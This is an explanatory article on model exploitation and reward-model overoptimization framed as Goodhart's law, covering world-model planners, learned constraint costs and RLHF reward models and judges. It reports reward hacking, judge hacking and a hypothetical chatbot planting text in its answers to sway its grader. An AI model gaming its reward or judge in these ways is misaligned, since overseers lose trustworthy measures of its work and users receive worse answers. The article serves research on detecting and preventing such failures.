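# Model exploitation and reward-model overoptimization as forms of Goodhart's law

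## Learned models, proxies and Goodhart's law

Model exploitation and reward-model overoptimization are failures of machine-learning systems that optimize a learned proxy for what their designers want. In model exploitation, the proxy is a world model, a neural network that predicts how an environment responds to actions, and the optimizer finds behaviour that succeeds only in the network's predictions. In reward-model overoptimization, the proxy is a learned grader, and the optimizer finds outputs that earn high grades without being good. Researchers commonly relate both to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

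*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates model exploitation with an agent that needs seven steps to reach its goal in a maze. The agent's world model wrongly lets it pass through a wall, so a planner that searches the model for the quickest route returns a three-step path, which ends at the wall in the real maze. A similar problem can arise when developers train a chatbot on scores from another language model that has no answer key. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that such a grader scores how plausible an answer looks, so training moves the chatbot toward fluent wrong answers. In both systems the optimizer works as designed, but the proxy, the learned or measured quantity it optimizes in place of the true objective, is flawed.

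### Returns and visit counts

The formal setting for both failures is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The standard description of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines as a tuple (S, A, T, d₀, r, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, d₀ is the distribution of starting states, r(s, a) is the reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The value of the policy, J(π), is its expected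 return.

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the maze gives a reward of 1 at the goal and γ is 0.9. A reward seven steps away then counts for 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, and a reward three steps away counts for about 0.73, so the path through the wall has a clearly higher return in the faulty model. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly the number of steps ahead that rewards matter. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

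There is another way to write the value of a policy, and it shows where a learned model can go wrong. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting γᵗ. This is the occupancy measure, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls its entries discounted visit counts. (Some authors multiply by 1 − γ so that the entries sum to 1.) Then

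J(π) = ⟨R, F⟩ = the sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × F(s, a).

Return is reward R times visit counts F. A wrong reward function distorts R, while a wrong world model distorts F by predicting visits that will never happen, such as the maze agent's visits to the far side of the wall. The same notation covers a chatbot if the prompt x is the state and the whole answer y is a single action. The policy is then π(y | x), and its visit counts are the probabilities of its answers.

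### World models and the planners that search them

Developers train a world model on recorded transitions, each made up of an observation, the agent's action and the next observation. When the observations are images, an encoder first turns each image into a list of numbers, its latent state z. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pretrained encoder fixed and trains a predictor f to minimize the squared distance between f(z_t, a_t) and the latent state of the next image. Other world models output a probability for each possible next state, and training maximizes the probability of the recorded ones. The recordings often come from another policy, such as a human expert, and in offline reinforcement learning the agent cannot collect more. Training does not check the model's predictions for states and actions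 missing from the recordings.

To look further ahead, a program performs a rollout, feeding each predicted state back into the model along with the next action. Models are usually trained to predict one step at a time, so small errors accumulate when a rollout chains many steps.

A planner uses rollouts to choose actions. When the goal is an image, it commonly scores a sequence of H actions by its planning cost, the squared distance between the predicted final latent state and the goal's latent state. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes the general form of such planners, which keep one or more candidates and repeatedly update them using the world model. Each update puts more optimization pressure on the model, which is the proxy here.

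The cross-entropy method (CEM) does this by sampling. It draws a batch of action sequences from a probability distribution, rolls each one out in the model, keeps the few with the lowest planning cost, refits the distribution to those few and draws again. After several rounds, the distribution has narrowed around sequences that the model scores well. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) stresses that only the predicted distance to the goal determines how the sequences rank.

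A gradient planner starts from one random sequence instead. Because the world model is differentiable, the planner can compute how a small change in each action would change the planning cost, and it shifts all the actions slightly in the direction that lowers it. It needs far fewer rollouts than CEM, but it has no sampling step to keep it near familiar behaviour. Either planner can be used for model predictive control, in which the agent executes only the first one or few actions of the plan, observes the real result and plans again.

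Some systems do not search at every decision. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) contrasts PlaNet, which plans online with CEM, with Dreamer, which trains a policy and a value function on trajectories that its world model generates. A third system, TD-MPC, plans over a short horizon and adds a learned estimate of the value beyond it. Dreamer's training updates put optimization pressure on the model, and the finished policy retains the results of that search.

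### Planning cost and constraint cost

A planning cost, the quantity a planner tries to minimize, can be misleading even when the world model is accurate. Mylonas and Spyropoulos point out that a position just across a wall from the goal may look almost identical to the goal and so receive a low planning cost, even though the only route to the goal is through a distant doorway.

A constraint cost is a signal of harm or rule-breaking, such as a collision. In the usual framework, the constrained MDP, the agent must maximize the reward return J_R(π) while keeping the constraint-cost return J_C(π) at or below a threshold d that the designer sets. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both returns under the true dynamics, which the agent does not know. In practice the agent often has only predictions. *SafeDreamer* (2023), for example, trains its policy on 15-step imagined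 rollouts in which the world model predicts both the rewards and the constraint costs.

An error in predicted harm can be more dangerous than a poor planning objective. If the model underestimates a plan's harm, the plan can pass the safety limit, and the search will select it if its predicted reward is also high. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) warn in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that actions predicted to satisfy every constraint can still cause real violations. The constraint itself may also be a learned proxy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) covers the case where the constraint is unwritten and the agent must infer it from preferences.

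### Reward models and AI judges

For most of what people ask of a chatbot there is no formula for a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this by asking people to compare answers. A labeler sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one, and developers then train a reward model, usually a language model with an added output that produces a single number, to agree with those choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(y) is the score of answer y, then

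P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y₁) − r(y₂)])).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would change no prediction. Scores are therefore meaningful only within one prompt, as *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes. Labelers' choices can also be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeler who rewards confidence when the answer is wrong. A reward model that fits such labels perfectly will reproduce the labeler's mistake.

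An AI judge is a language model that a developer prompts to grade outputs, usually without training it on preferences for the task. Its grade can be used as a training reward or to select among answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, observe that developers use such judges where no answer key exists, in the hope that the judge's knowledge will pass to the model in training. A judge is quick to set up and can follow written criteria. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, its weaknesses include overconfidence and sensitivity to the order of the options. Some judges can be fooled by a single token (a word fragment).

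### KL divergence and best-of-n sampling

Training against a reward model changes the policy, and researchers need a measure of how much. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy:

KL(π ‖ π_init) = the average, over answers y drawn from π, of log[π(y | x) / π_init(y | x)].

The divergence is zero when the policies agree. If the initial policy gave a particular answer one time in eight and the new policy always gives it, the divergence is log 8, about 2.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the new policy can give an answer that the initial policy never could, the divergence is infinite. Many RLHF systems maximize the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where the coefficient β sets how heavily to penalize moving away from the initial policy.

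Best-of-n sampling optimizes against the reward model without any training. The system draws n answers from the initial policy, scores them all with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this formula to put best-of-n on the same axis as reinforcement learning. KL is a fair measure of optimization pressure within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect, and they point out that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward.

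### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when policymakers start using it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, narrow this to cases where optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

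**Regressional Goodhart** occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus random error, because choosing the highest proxy also selects for favourable error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, when height correlates imperfectly with ability. If the goal and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of any apparent advantage is error, so an option that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. A CEM planner that compares a thousand action sequences in a slightly noisy model will tend to pick one whose predicted cost is too low. Similarly, the highest-scoring of 16 chatbot answers probably owes part of its score to luck. Gao and colleagues show that under the assumptions above the true value still rises with the proxy, but more slowly, so this kind of noise cannot explain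 a policy that gets worse as its score improves.

**Extremal Goodhart** can explain it. In this variant, optimization pushes the system out of the range in which anyone observed the proxy and the goal together, and their relationship fails there. Suppose the maze recordings contain only moves along open corridors. The rule "each move shifts the agent one cell" is then true of every recorded transition, and a planner that applies it at a wall gets the three-step path. Gao and colleagues give the example of length for a graded policy. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening them well past the point where length helps. They attribute the declines they measured mainly to this variant.

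**Causal Goodhart** occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated for a reason that the optimizer's action bypasses. Suppose a warehouse robot's operators sent it toward a door only when they knew the door was unlocked. In the recordings, the door opens when the robot drives at it, so the world model learns to predict that it will. A planner that relies on this model will sometimes send the robot to a locked door. More recordings from the same operators would not help, because they wouldn't include what the operators knew. Answer length can fail as a proxy in this way as well as by extrapolation. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a policy that adds words without adding information raises the score without improving the answer.

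**Adversarial Goodhart** requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example, possibly a legend, of British authorities in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. For a planner, the other agent is someone in its environment. A self-driving car's world model may predict that drivers at a junction will wait because they did in the recordings, but drivers who discover how cautiously the car brakes can stop waiting. For a graded policy, the other agent could be the policy itself. A chatbot would fit the definition if it pursued its own aim and planted text in its answers to sway the judge. If training had merely pushed it toward such text, with no aim behind it, the case looks more like extremal Goodhart, and it may be hard to tell the two apart from the outputs alone. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too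 weak for adversarial strategies, and cautioned that their scaling laws might no longer hold once models became capable of them.

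## How planners exploit learned dynamics and cost models

In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) say that model exploitation happens when a search over actions finds places where a learned model's errors make the outcome look better than it is. An error does harm only if the search reaches it, so the maze agent's faulty model would be harmless if the planner compared only routes along the corridors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formally defines model exploitation in terms of two policies that the model and the environment rank in opposite orders.

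### Other reasons why plans fail

A plan can also do worse than predicted because of ordinary model error. If a person writes a plan by hand and runs it through the model, the predicted cost will be somewhat too high or too low, and over many such plans the errors may well cancel out. They will not cancel for plans that a planner returns, because a search for the lowest predicted cost also selects for errors that make the prediction too low. One way to test for this is to execute a batch of plans that nobody optimized and a batch of the planner's plans, then compare how far each falls short of its predictions. Levine and colleagues add that the planner's choices determine which states the model has to predict, and these may be unlike the recorded ones.

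Compounding error also occurs without an optimizer. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and one mistake spoils everything after it, a 50-step prediction is right only about 36% of the time. Ibarz and colleagues give the example of a robot touching an object, after which the predicted and real trajectories can quickly diverge even though the one-step error is small. Exploitation can happen in a single step, as when the maze agent walks through the wall, but long rollouts make it easier because they contain more predictions that could be wrong in ways that make a plan look better than it is.

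Planner overfitting is the concept closest to model exploitation. Jiang and colleagues formalized it in 2015 for models fitted to scarce data, where a planner can find shortcuts that exist only because of chance patterns in the sample. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* treats the two concepts as overlapping. Overfitting results from having too little data, so more recordings of the same kind should fix it, but exploitation can have other causes. For instance, if the recordings contain systematically wrong labels, a model trained on a million of them will still be wrong, and a planner can still exploit the error.

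### The name and the Doom experiment

The term "model exploitation" has no single origin. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, researchers inherited the underlying worry from control theory, and by the early 2010s they were writing about "model bias", as Deisenroth and Rasmussen did in their 2011 paper on PILCO, a method that learns a controller from a probabilistic model. Schneider had used "exploit" in a similar way in a 1996 paper on learning control, and in 2018 Kurutach and colleagues described policies as exploiting the regions where a learned model is uncertain. The exact phrase became common after papers by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and Janner and colleagues in 2019.

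The best-known early example is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The paper describes an agent trained entirely inside a learned copy of a scene from the video game *Doom*, where the agent has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second, recurrent network learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. A controller with 1,088 parameters then learned to survive as long as possible in the predicted game, where an episode lasts at most 2,100 steps.

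In early runs, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the predicted monsters from shooting at all in some episodes, and when a fireball did start to form, it could move so that the fireball disappeared. These tricks don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller received the recurrent network's hidden state as an input, which is a bit like giving a player access to the game engine's memory, and which made the tricks easier to find.

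Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to add randomness. The recurrent network outputs a probability distribution for the next frame, and a temperature setting controls how widely the program samples from it. At a high temperature, the predicted fireballs move more erratically, making it harder for the controller to exploit a quirk of the model. They trained controllers at five temperatures and ran each for 100 episodes in the real game. The scores are the average number of steps survived, with standard deviations.

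| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A random policy scored 210 in the game, so the two controllers that looked nearly perfect in the model were slightly worse than random. A designer who chose the temperature by the score in the model would have picked the worst of the five controllers. The best controller, trained at a temperature of 1.15, beat the top public leaderboard score of 820, but the designers had to test in the real game to identify that temperature. At 1.30 the score fell again because the predicted game had become too hard to learn from.

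The low-temperature rows only partly show exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the predicted monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does, because the sampled predictions never switch to the outcome in which a fireball forms. Almost anything the controller does will earn a full score, so it does not have to search for a loophole. The vanishing fireballs are the clearer example of exploitation because the controller's own movements produced the error.

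Planners that replan at every step can fail in the same way. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), a simulated robot had to swing a ball into a cup, and the planner commonly tried to pass the ball through the cup's bottom. The learned model often predicted more reward than the agent collected, which did not happen when the planner used the true dynamics. A model's fit to the data also did not reliably indicate how well an agent could plan with it.

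*Dream-MPC* (2026), by contrast, found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, where a two-link pendulum has to swing upright, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper explains that the planner looked only a short way ahead and planned again at every step, so it could correct for a bad prediction before the error grew. This was one task, and the paper notes that its models for other environments may be less accurate.

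### Longer searches, worse plans

If planners find a model's errors by searching, then searching for longer should sometimes make plans worse. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, using world models that other researchers had released. Their title refers to a known weakness of image classifiers. A program can adjust an image until a classifier is confident that it shows a cat, though the result may look like a mosaic of coloured blocks. Similarly, a program that adjusts a plan until a world model predicts success may produce a plan that fails. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it does not.

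The main experiment used the DINO-WM world model on Wall, a task where an agent must go through a door between two rooms to reach a position given by a goal image. The planner was the cross-entropy method (CEM) with its released settings of 30 iterations, each sampling 300 sequences and keeping the best 30. Tian and colleagues ran it on 148 problems and executed the current plan in the simulator after every iteration, always from the starting position. They then compared each plan's predicted cost with its true cost, computed from the frame the simulator reached.

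The share of problems solved rose to 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The same divergence appeared with a different world model, LeWM, but success dropped much less. It fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

These averages understate what happened to individual problems, because a long search solves some problems while it loses others. Tian and colleagues therefore measured how often the final plan failed on problems that the planner had solved at some iteration. On Wall, the planner solved 122 of the 148 problems at some point, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122 (52%). For every problem where they could compare the plan that worked with the final plan that failed, 61 on Wall and 21 on Cube, the failing plan had the lower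 predicted cost.

Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from one iteration and measured how much of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. On Wall, an average of 85% carried over at iteration 10 and 44% at iteration 20, so by then the planner was selecting mostly on the model's errors.

The test covered thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which averages all the sampled sequences with weights that rise steeply as the predicted cost falls. The last two columns below give the final plan's success rate without replanning, first for the planner alone and then with the repair described in the next part.

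| Task | Planner | World model | Solved problems lost | Success alone | Success with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Reacher | CEM | LeWM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Cube | CEM | LeWM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
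| PushT | CEM | LeWM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| PushT | CEM | JEPA-WM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| PushT | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Seven of the thirteen combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The seven include both planners and all three world models, so the problem is not specific to one planner or world model.

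Tian and colleagues traced the large DINO-WM losses on Wall to an unusual defect in the released training data, where the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one unit in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so it underestimates by half how far an action changes the position. Its error on held-out data looked normal, but the planner exploited the discrepancy by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose from 0.39 to 0.82 and the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%. The same fine-tuning on the original labels reached only 0.42 on a set of 50 problems. This exploitation did not result from scarce data, and the most striking numbers in the study come from a data defect that may not affect other models. The study gives no such explanation for Cube or Reacher.

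Forbidding actions outside the range of the training data raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52 and cut the share of lost problems to 37%. On Cube it left that share at 16% and slightly lowered success, because only 3% of the actions were out of range. The bad plans there combined in-range actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. On TwoRoom the share of lost problems fell to 1%, but success also fell, from 0.77 to 0.70.

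Detecting the bad plans was just as hard. Tian and colleagues tried several scores and measured each by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one, where 0.5 is chance. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. Scores based on the size of the actions reached up to 0.63 on Wall and 0.56 on Cube. The scores did poorly because the planner has already optimized the predicted trajectory to end near the goal, so a bad plan's predicted ending looks like an ordinary frame and only the predicted path to it is suspicious.

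### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues use this in their proposed repair. A plan contains both actions and predicted states, and the two should be consistent. If the model predicts that the agent moves one unit to the right, the planned actions should be ones that move an agent one unit to the right. The round-trip check measures this consistency in four steps.

1. Before any planning, a small network learns from the world model's own training data to look at two consecutive latent states and estimate the action between them. This is an inverse dynamics model.
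2. During planning, the world model predicts the states for each candidate sequence as usual.
3. The small network estimates an action for every predicted transition, and the program computes the squared difference from the planned action, averaged over the plan. This average is the residual r.
4. The planner ranks the candidates by predicted cost + β × (σ_cost/σ_r) × r, where σ_cost and σ_r are the standard deviations of the predicted cost and the residual over the current candidates. The ratio puts the two on the same scale, and β sets the weight of the check.

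The check only has to change how candidates rank within one search, so it doesn't need a threshold that separates good plans from bad ones. If the best bad plan has a lower predicted cost than the best good plan, the planner will still choose the good one as long as the bad plan's residual is larger by enough to outweigh the difference in predicted cost.

Step 3 is complicated because these world models predict only one state for every block of five actions, and most of the design follows from this. Many different blocks lead from one state to the same next state, so the two states don't determine the five separate actions. For example, if the planned block for movement along a line is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), a network given only the start and end states can do no better than predict (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The plan then gets a squared-difference penalty of 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.80, although nothing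 is wrong with it. If the program compares only the sums of the blocks, which are both 1, the penalty is zero.

The check therefore uses the sum of the actions in each block. On TwoRoom, a network that estimated these sums achieved an R² of 0.96 on held-out data, where 1 is a perfect prediction. A network that estimated the separate actions got −0.04, no better than always guessing the average. ACID, an earlier method with the same kind of penalty, compares separate actions. When Tian and colleagues used that target at ACID's published weights, success on Wall was 0.64, compared with 0.76 with sums and 0.39 with neither. On Cube, the figures were 0.71, 0.79 and 0.64.

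The check added between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time and required no retraining of the world model. Other remedies did worse on Wall. Stopping the search at its best iteration, which can't be known in advance, gave 0.56, and sampling three times as many sequences gave 0.45. A penalty on disagreement among five versions of the predictor reached 0.61. The check came fairly close to the 0.82 of the model with corrected labels, without using any information about the labels.

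How well the check works depends on what can be inferred about the actions from the states. On Wall, TwoRoom and Cube, the actions in a block add up, so the change between two states gives their sum. On Reacher, the actions are torques on an arm's joints, whose effects do not simply add up, and the check raised success only from 0.37 to 0.41. The check also lowered success where the planner had little to repair, from 0.67 to 0.52 on PushT under JEPA-WM and from 1.00 to 0.92 on PointMaze. Tian and colleagues recommend first running the test for lost problems on about 50 problems and leaving a planner alone if it loses few.

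Replanning hides much of the effect, which agrees with the explanation in *Dream-MPC*. With replanning, the unrepaired planner solved 0.88 of the Wall problems and the repaired one 0.89. This is partly because the benchmark's released settings stop each search after 10 iterations, before the plans start to get worse. On Cube, the repair still raised success with replanning from 0.70 to 0.81. A benchmark that reports only success with replanning can therefore report high success even when many single searches end in a failing plan, which matters when the first plan does something the agent cannot undo.

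### Learned planning costs

Roboticists have also started to learn the planning cost by training a scorer on human preferences. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested whether a planner exploits such a scorer when the dynamics are perfect. They ran MPPI in the true simulator, so any failure was due to the scorer, and varied how strongly the planner favoured the highest-scoring plans. In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. The planner sampled its plans around a policy copied from demonstrations, which opened the drawer every time and earned a return of 898. The scorer was trained on 300 comparisons by one person. When the planner favoured high-scoring plans only weakly, it earned 851 and always opened the drawer. When it favoured them strongly, it earned 216 and never opened the drawer in 20 runs, because the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle.

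Hard search earned 1,090 with the true reward, so the search itself was not the problem. The scorer also did very well on the usual check, agreeing with 97% of the held-out comparisons. Bakshi and Bose trace the failure to 55 pairs that the person could not rank. When they ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they kept only the pairs that the person had ranked, still ordered by true return, it never opened the drawer. Late in its search, a planner is choosing between nearly equal plans, so it depends on the comparisons that the labels leave out.

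Bakshi and Bose conclude that designers should check a scorer on the plans that the planner proposes. One scorer for a drawer task, trained on 500 synthetic comparisons, was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return on the planner's proposals. Exploitation did not occur on every task, and on a window-opening task harder search helped however few labels the scorer was trained on. Bakshi and Bose also repeated the drawer experiment with a learned dynamics model in place of the simulator. With the true reward, hard search reached a return of 1,013 and still beat the copied policy. With the learned scorer, the return fell from 842 to 650 as the search got harder. The scorer did more harm than the learned dynamics in that experiment, though the tasks were simple and most settings had only ten runs.

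### Learned limits on harm

An error that shifts every plan's score by the same amount does not affect a planner that only ranks plans. The same kind of error in a constraint cost can change which plans appear acceptable, because the planner compares that cost with a fixed limit. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that reward estimates can be less accurate because they only have to put the actions in the right order.

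Random errors also cause trouble, because the planner selects among them. Suppose a delivery robot must keep the constraint cost of its route at or below 10. Ordinary routes have a true constraint cost of 8 and a reward of 5, while shortcuts close to pedestrians have a true constraint cost of 12 and a reward of 9. The robot's model predicts rewards correctly, and its predictions of constraint cost are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The planner discards every route with a predicted constraint cost above 10 and takes the remaining route with the highest reward.

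A shortcut passes the constraint check if the model underestimates its cost by at least 2, which happens 16% of the time. If the planner considers ten shortcuts, the chance that at least one passes is 82%, and with fifty it is over 99.9%. The shortcuts that pass have an average predicted cost of about 9, but their true cost is still 12. The model is equally accurate however many shortcuts the planner considers, but more candidates give the planner more chances to find a harmful route whose cost the model underestimates. Because these routes also have higher rewards, the planner always chooses one if any pass.

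Safe reinforcement learning offers direct evidence of such underestimation in trained policies. Many of its algorithms use a cost critic, a network that estimates the total future constraint cost of an action, and train the policy to lower that estimate whenever it is over the limit. Minimizing a noisy estimate makes it too low on average. If two actions each have a true cost of 10 and the critic's estimate of each is independently off by +2 or −2 with equal probability, the lower estimate is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. Because the critic learns from its own estimates at later states, the bias spreads to earlier ones.

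Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the critic's estimate of constraint cost with the real cost in SAC-Lag, an algorithm that adjusts a penalty on the estimated cost as training proceeds. They measured the real cost by running the current policy for 100 episodes. The estimate was far too low, and the policy often exceeded the cost limit. The penalty made this worse because it rises or falls depending on whether the estimate is above or below the limit, so a small error near the limit can push it in the wrong direction.

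Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found the same bias in two other algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian. In measurements of 1,000 episodes each, the critics consistently underestimated the constraint cost in several environments during training. The researchers argue that such algorithms keep breaking their limits because this bias makes actions with a high reward and a high true cost look safe, so the policy moves toward them. Adding an extra cost during training near unsafe states the agent had already visited reduced the violations considerably.

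Both experiments trained policies against a learned critic, and neither used a planner that searches a learned dynamics model. Selection works in much the same way in such a planner, but the planner can underestimate harm in two ways. Its world model can fail to predict a collision, and its constraint model can assign too low a cost to a predicted collision. Either error is enough for the plan to appear to stay within the cost limit. Neither experiment measures how often the two errors occur together.

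## How policies exploit reward models and AI judges

Training a chatbot on a reward model's scores is a search through a learned proxy, like planning in a world model, but it produces a changed policy instead of a plan. The proxy score and the gold reward usually rise together at first, because a reward model that predicts people's choices well favours better answers. Reward-model overoptimization is the later phase, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold reward falls. A designer who sees only the proxy score can't tell when the gold reward starts to fall.

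Gao and colleagues treat overoptimization as a special case of reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend, whether or not the reward comes from a learned model. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for each item it picks up could hack this hand-written rule by tipping out its bin and picking up the same items again.

An AI judge may also accept many wrong answers before training begins. If training makes the policy produce more of them, the score rises, but the gold reward may never have risen. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measures how fast and how far training exploits these initial false positives, and does not claim to measure overoptimization in Gao's sense. All the errors of a frozen reward model exist before training, so the two cases differ in whether the initial policy already gives the overrated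 answers or starts giving them only after training has changed it. Stopping in time preserves a real gain in gold reward in the case of overoptimization, but not when the policy has only learned to produce more false positives, because there was no gain.

### How the gold reward rises and falls

To measure overoptimization, researchers need a true objective that they can query many thousands of times, which makes human labelers too expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following system. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement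 learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial policy's average gold reward to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α governs the early rise and β governs how strongly the curve bends down. The coefficients differ between the two methods. A little calculus gives the best stopping points. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), and is back at zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and is back at zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

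If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which is equivalent to choosing the best of about 150 answers. It returns to its starting level at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million answers. Best-of-n therefore requires too much computation long before it does its worst damage. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, since each training step starts from the policy the previous step produced. In these experiments, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

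Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted their results for n up to 60,000 well. They are less sure of the reinforcement-learning formula. It cannot be right at d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed another parameter.

For best-of-n sampling, both coefficients of the curve changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size and only β changed. For both methods, β fell as the reward model grew, so optimization against a larger reward model could go further before the gold reward started to fall. Gao and colleagues interpreted the lower β as a sign that larger reward models are more robust on unfamiliar answers.

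More preference data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons changed nothing, while using four times as many different comparisons helped a lot. The researchers were surprised that a larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, did not overoptimize more. It gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The researchers tried only two policy sizes.

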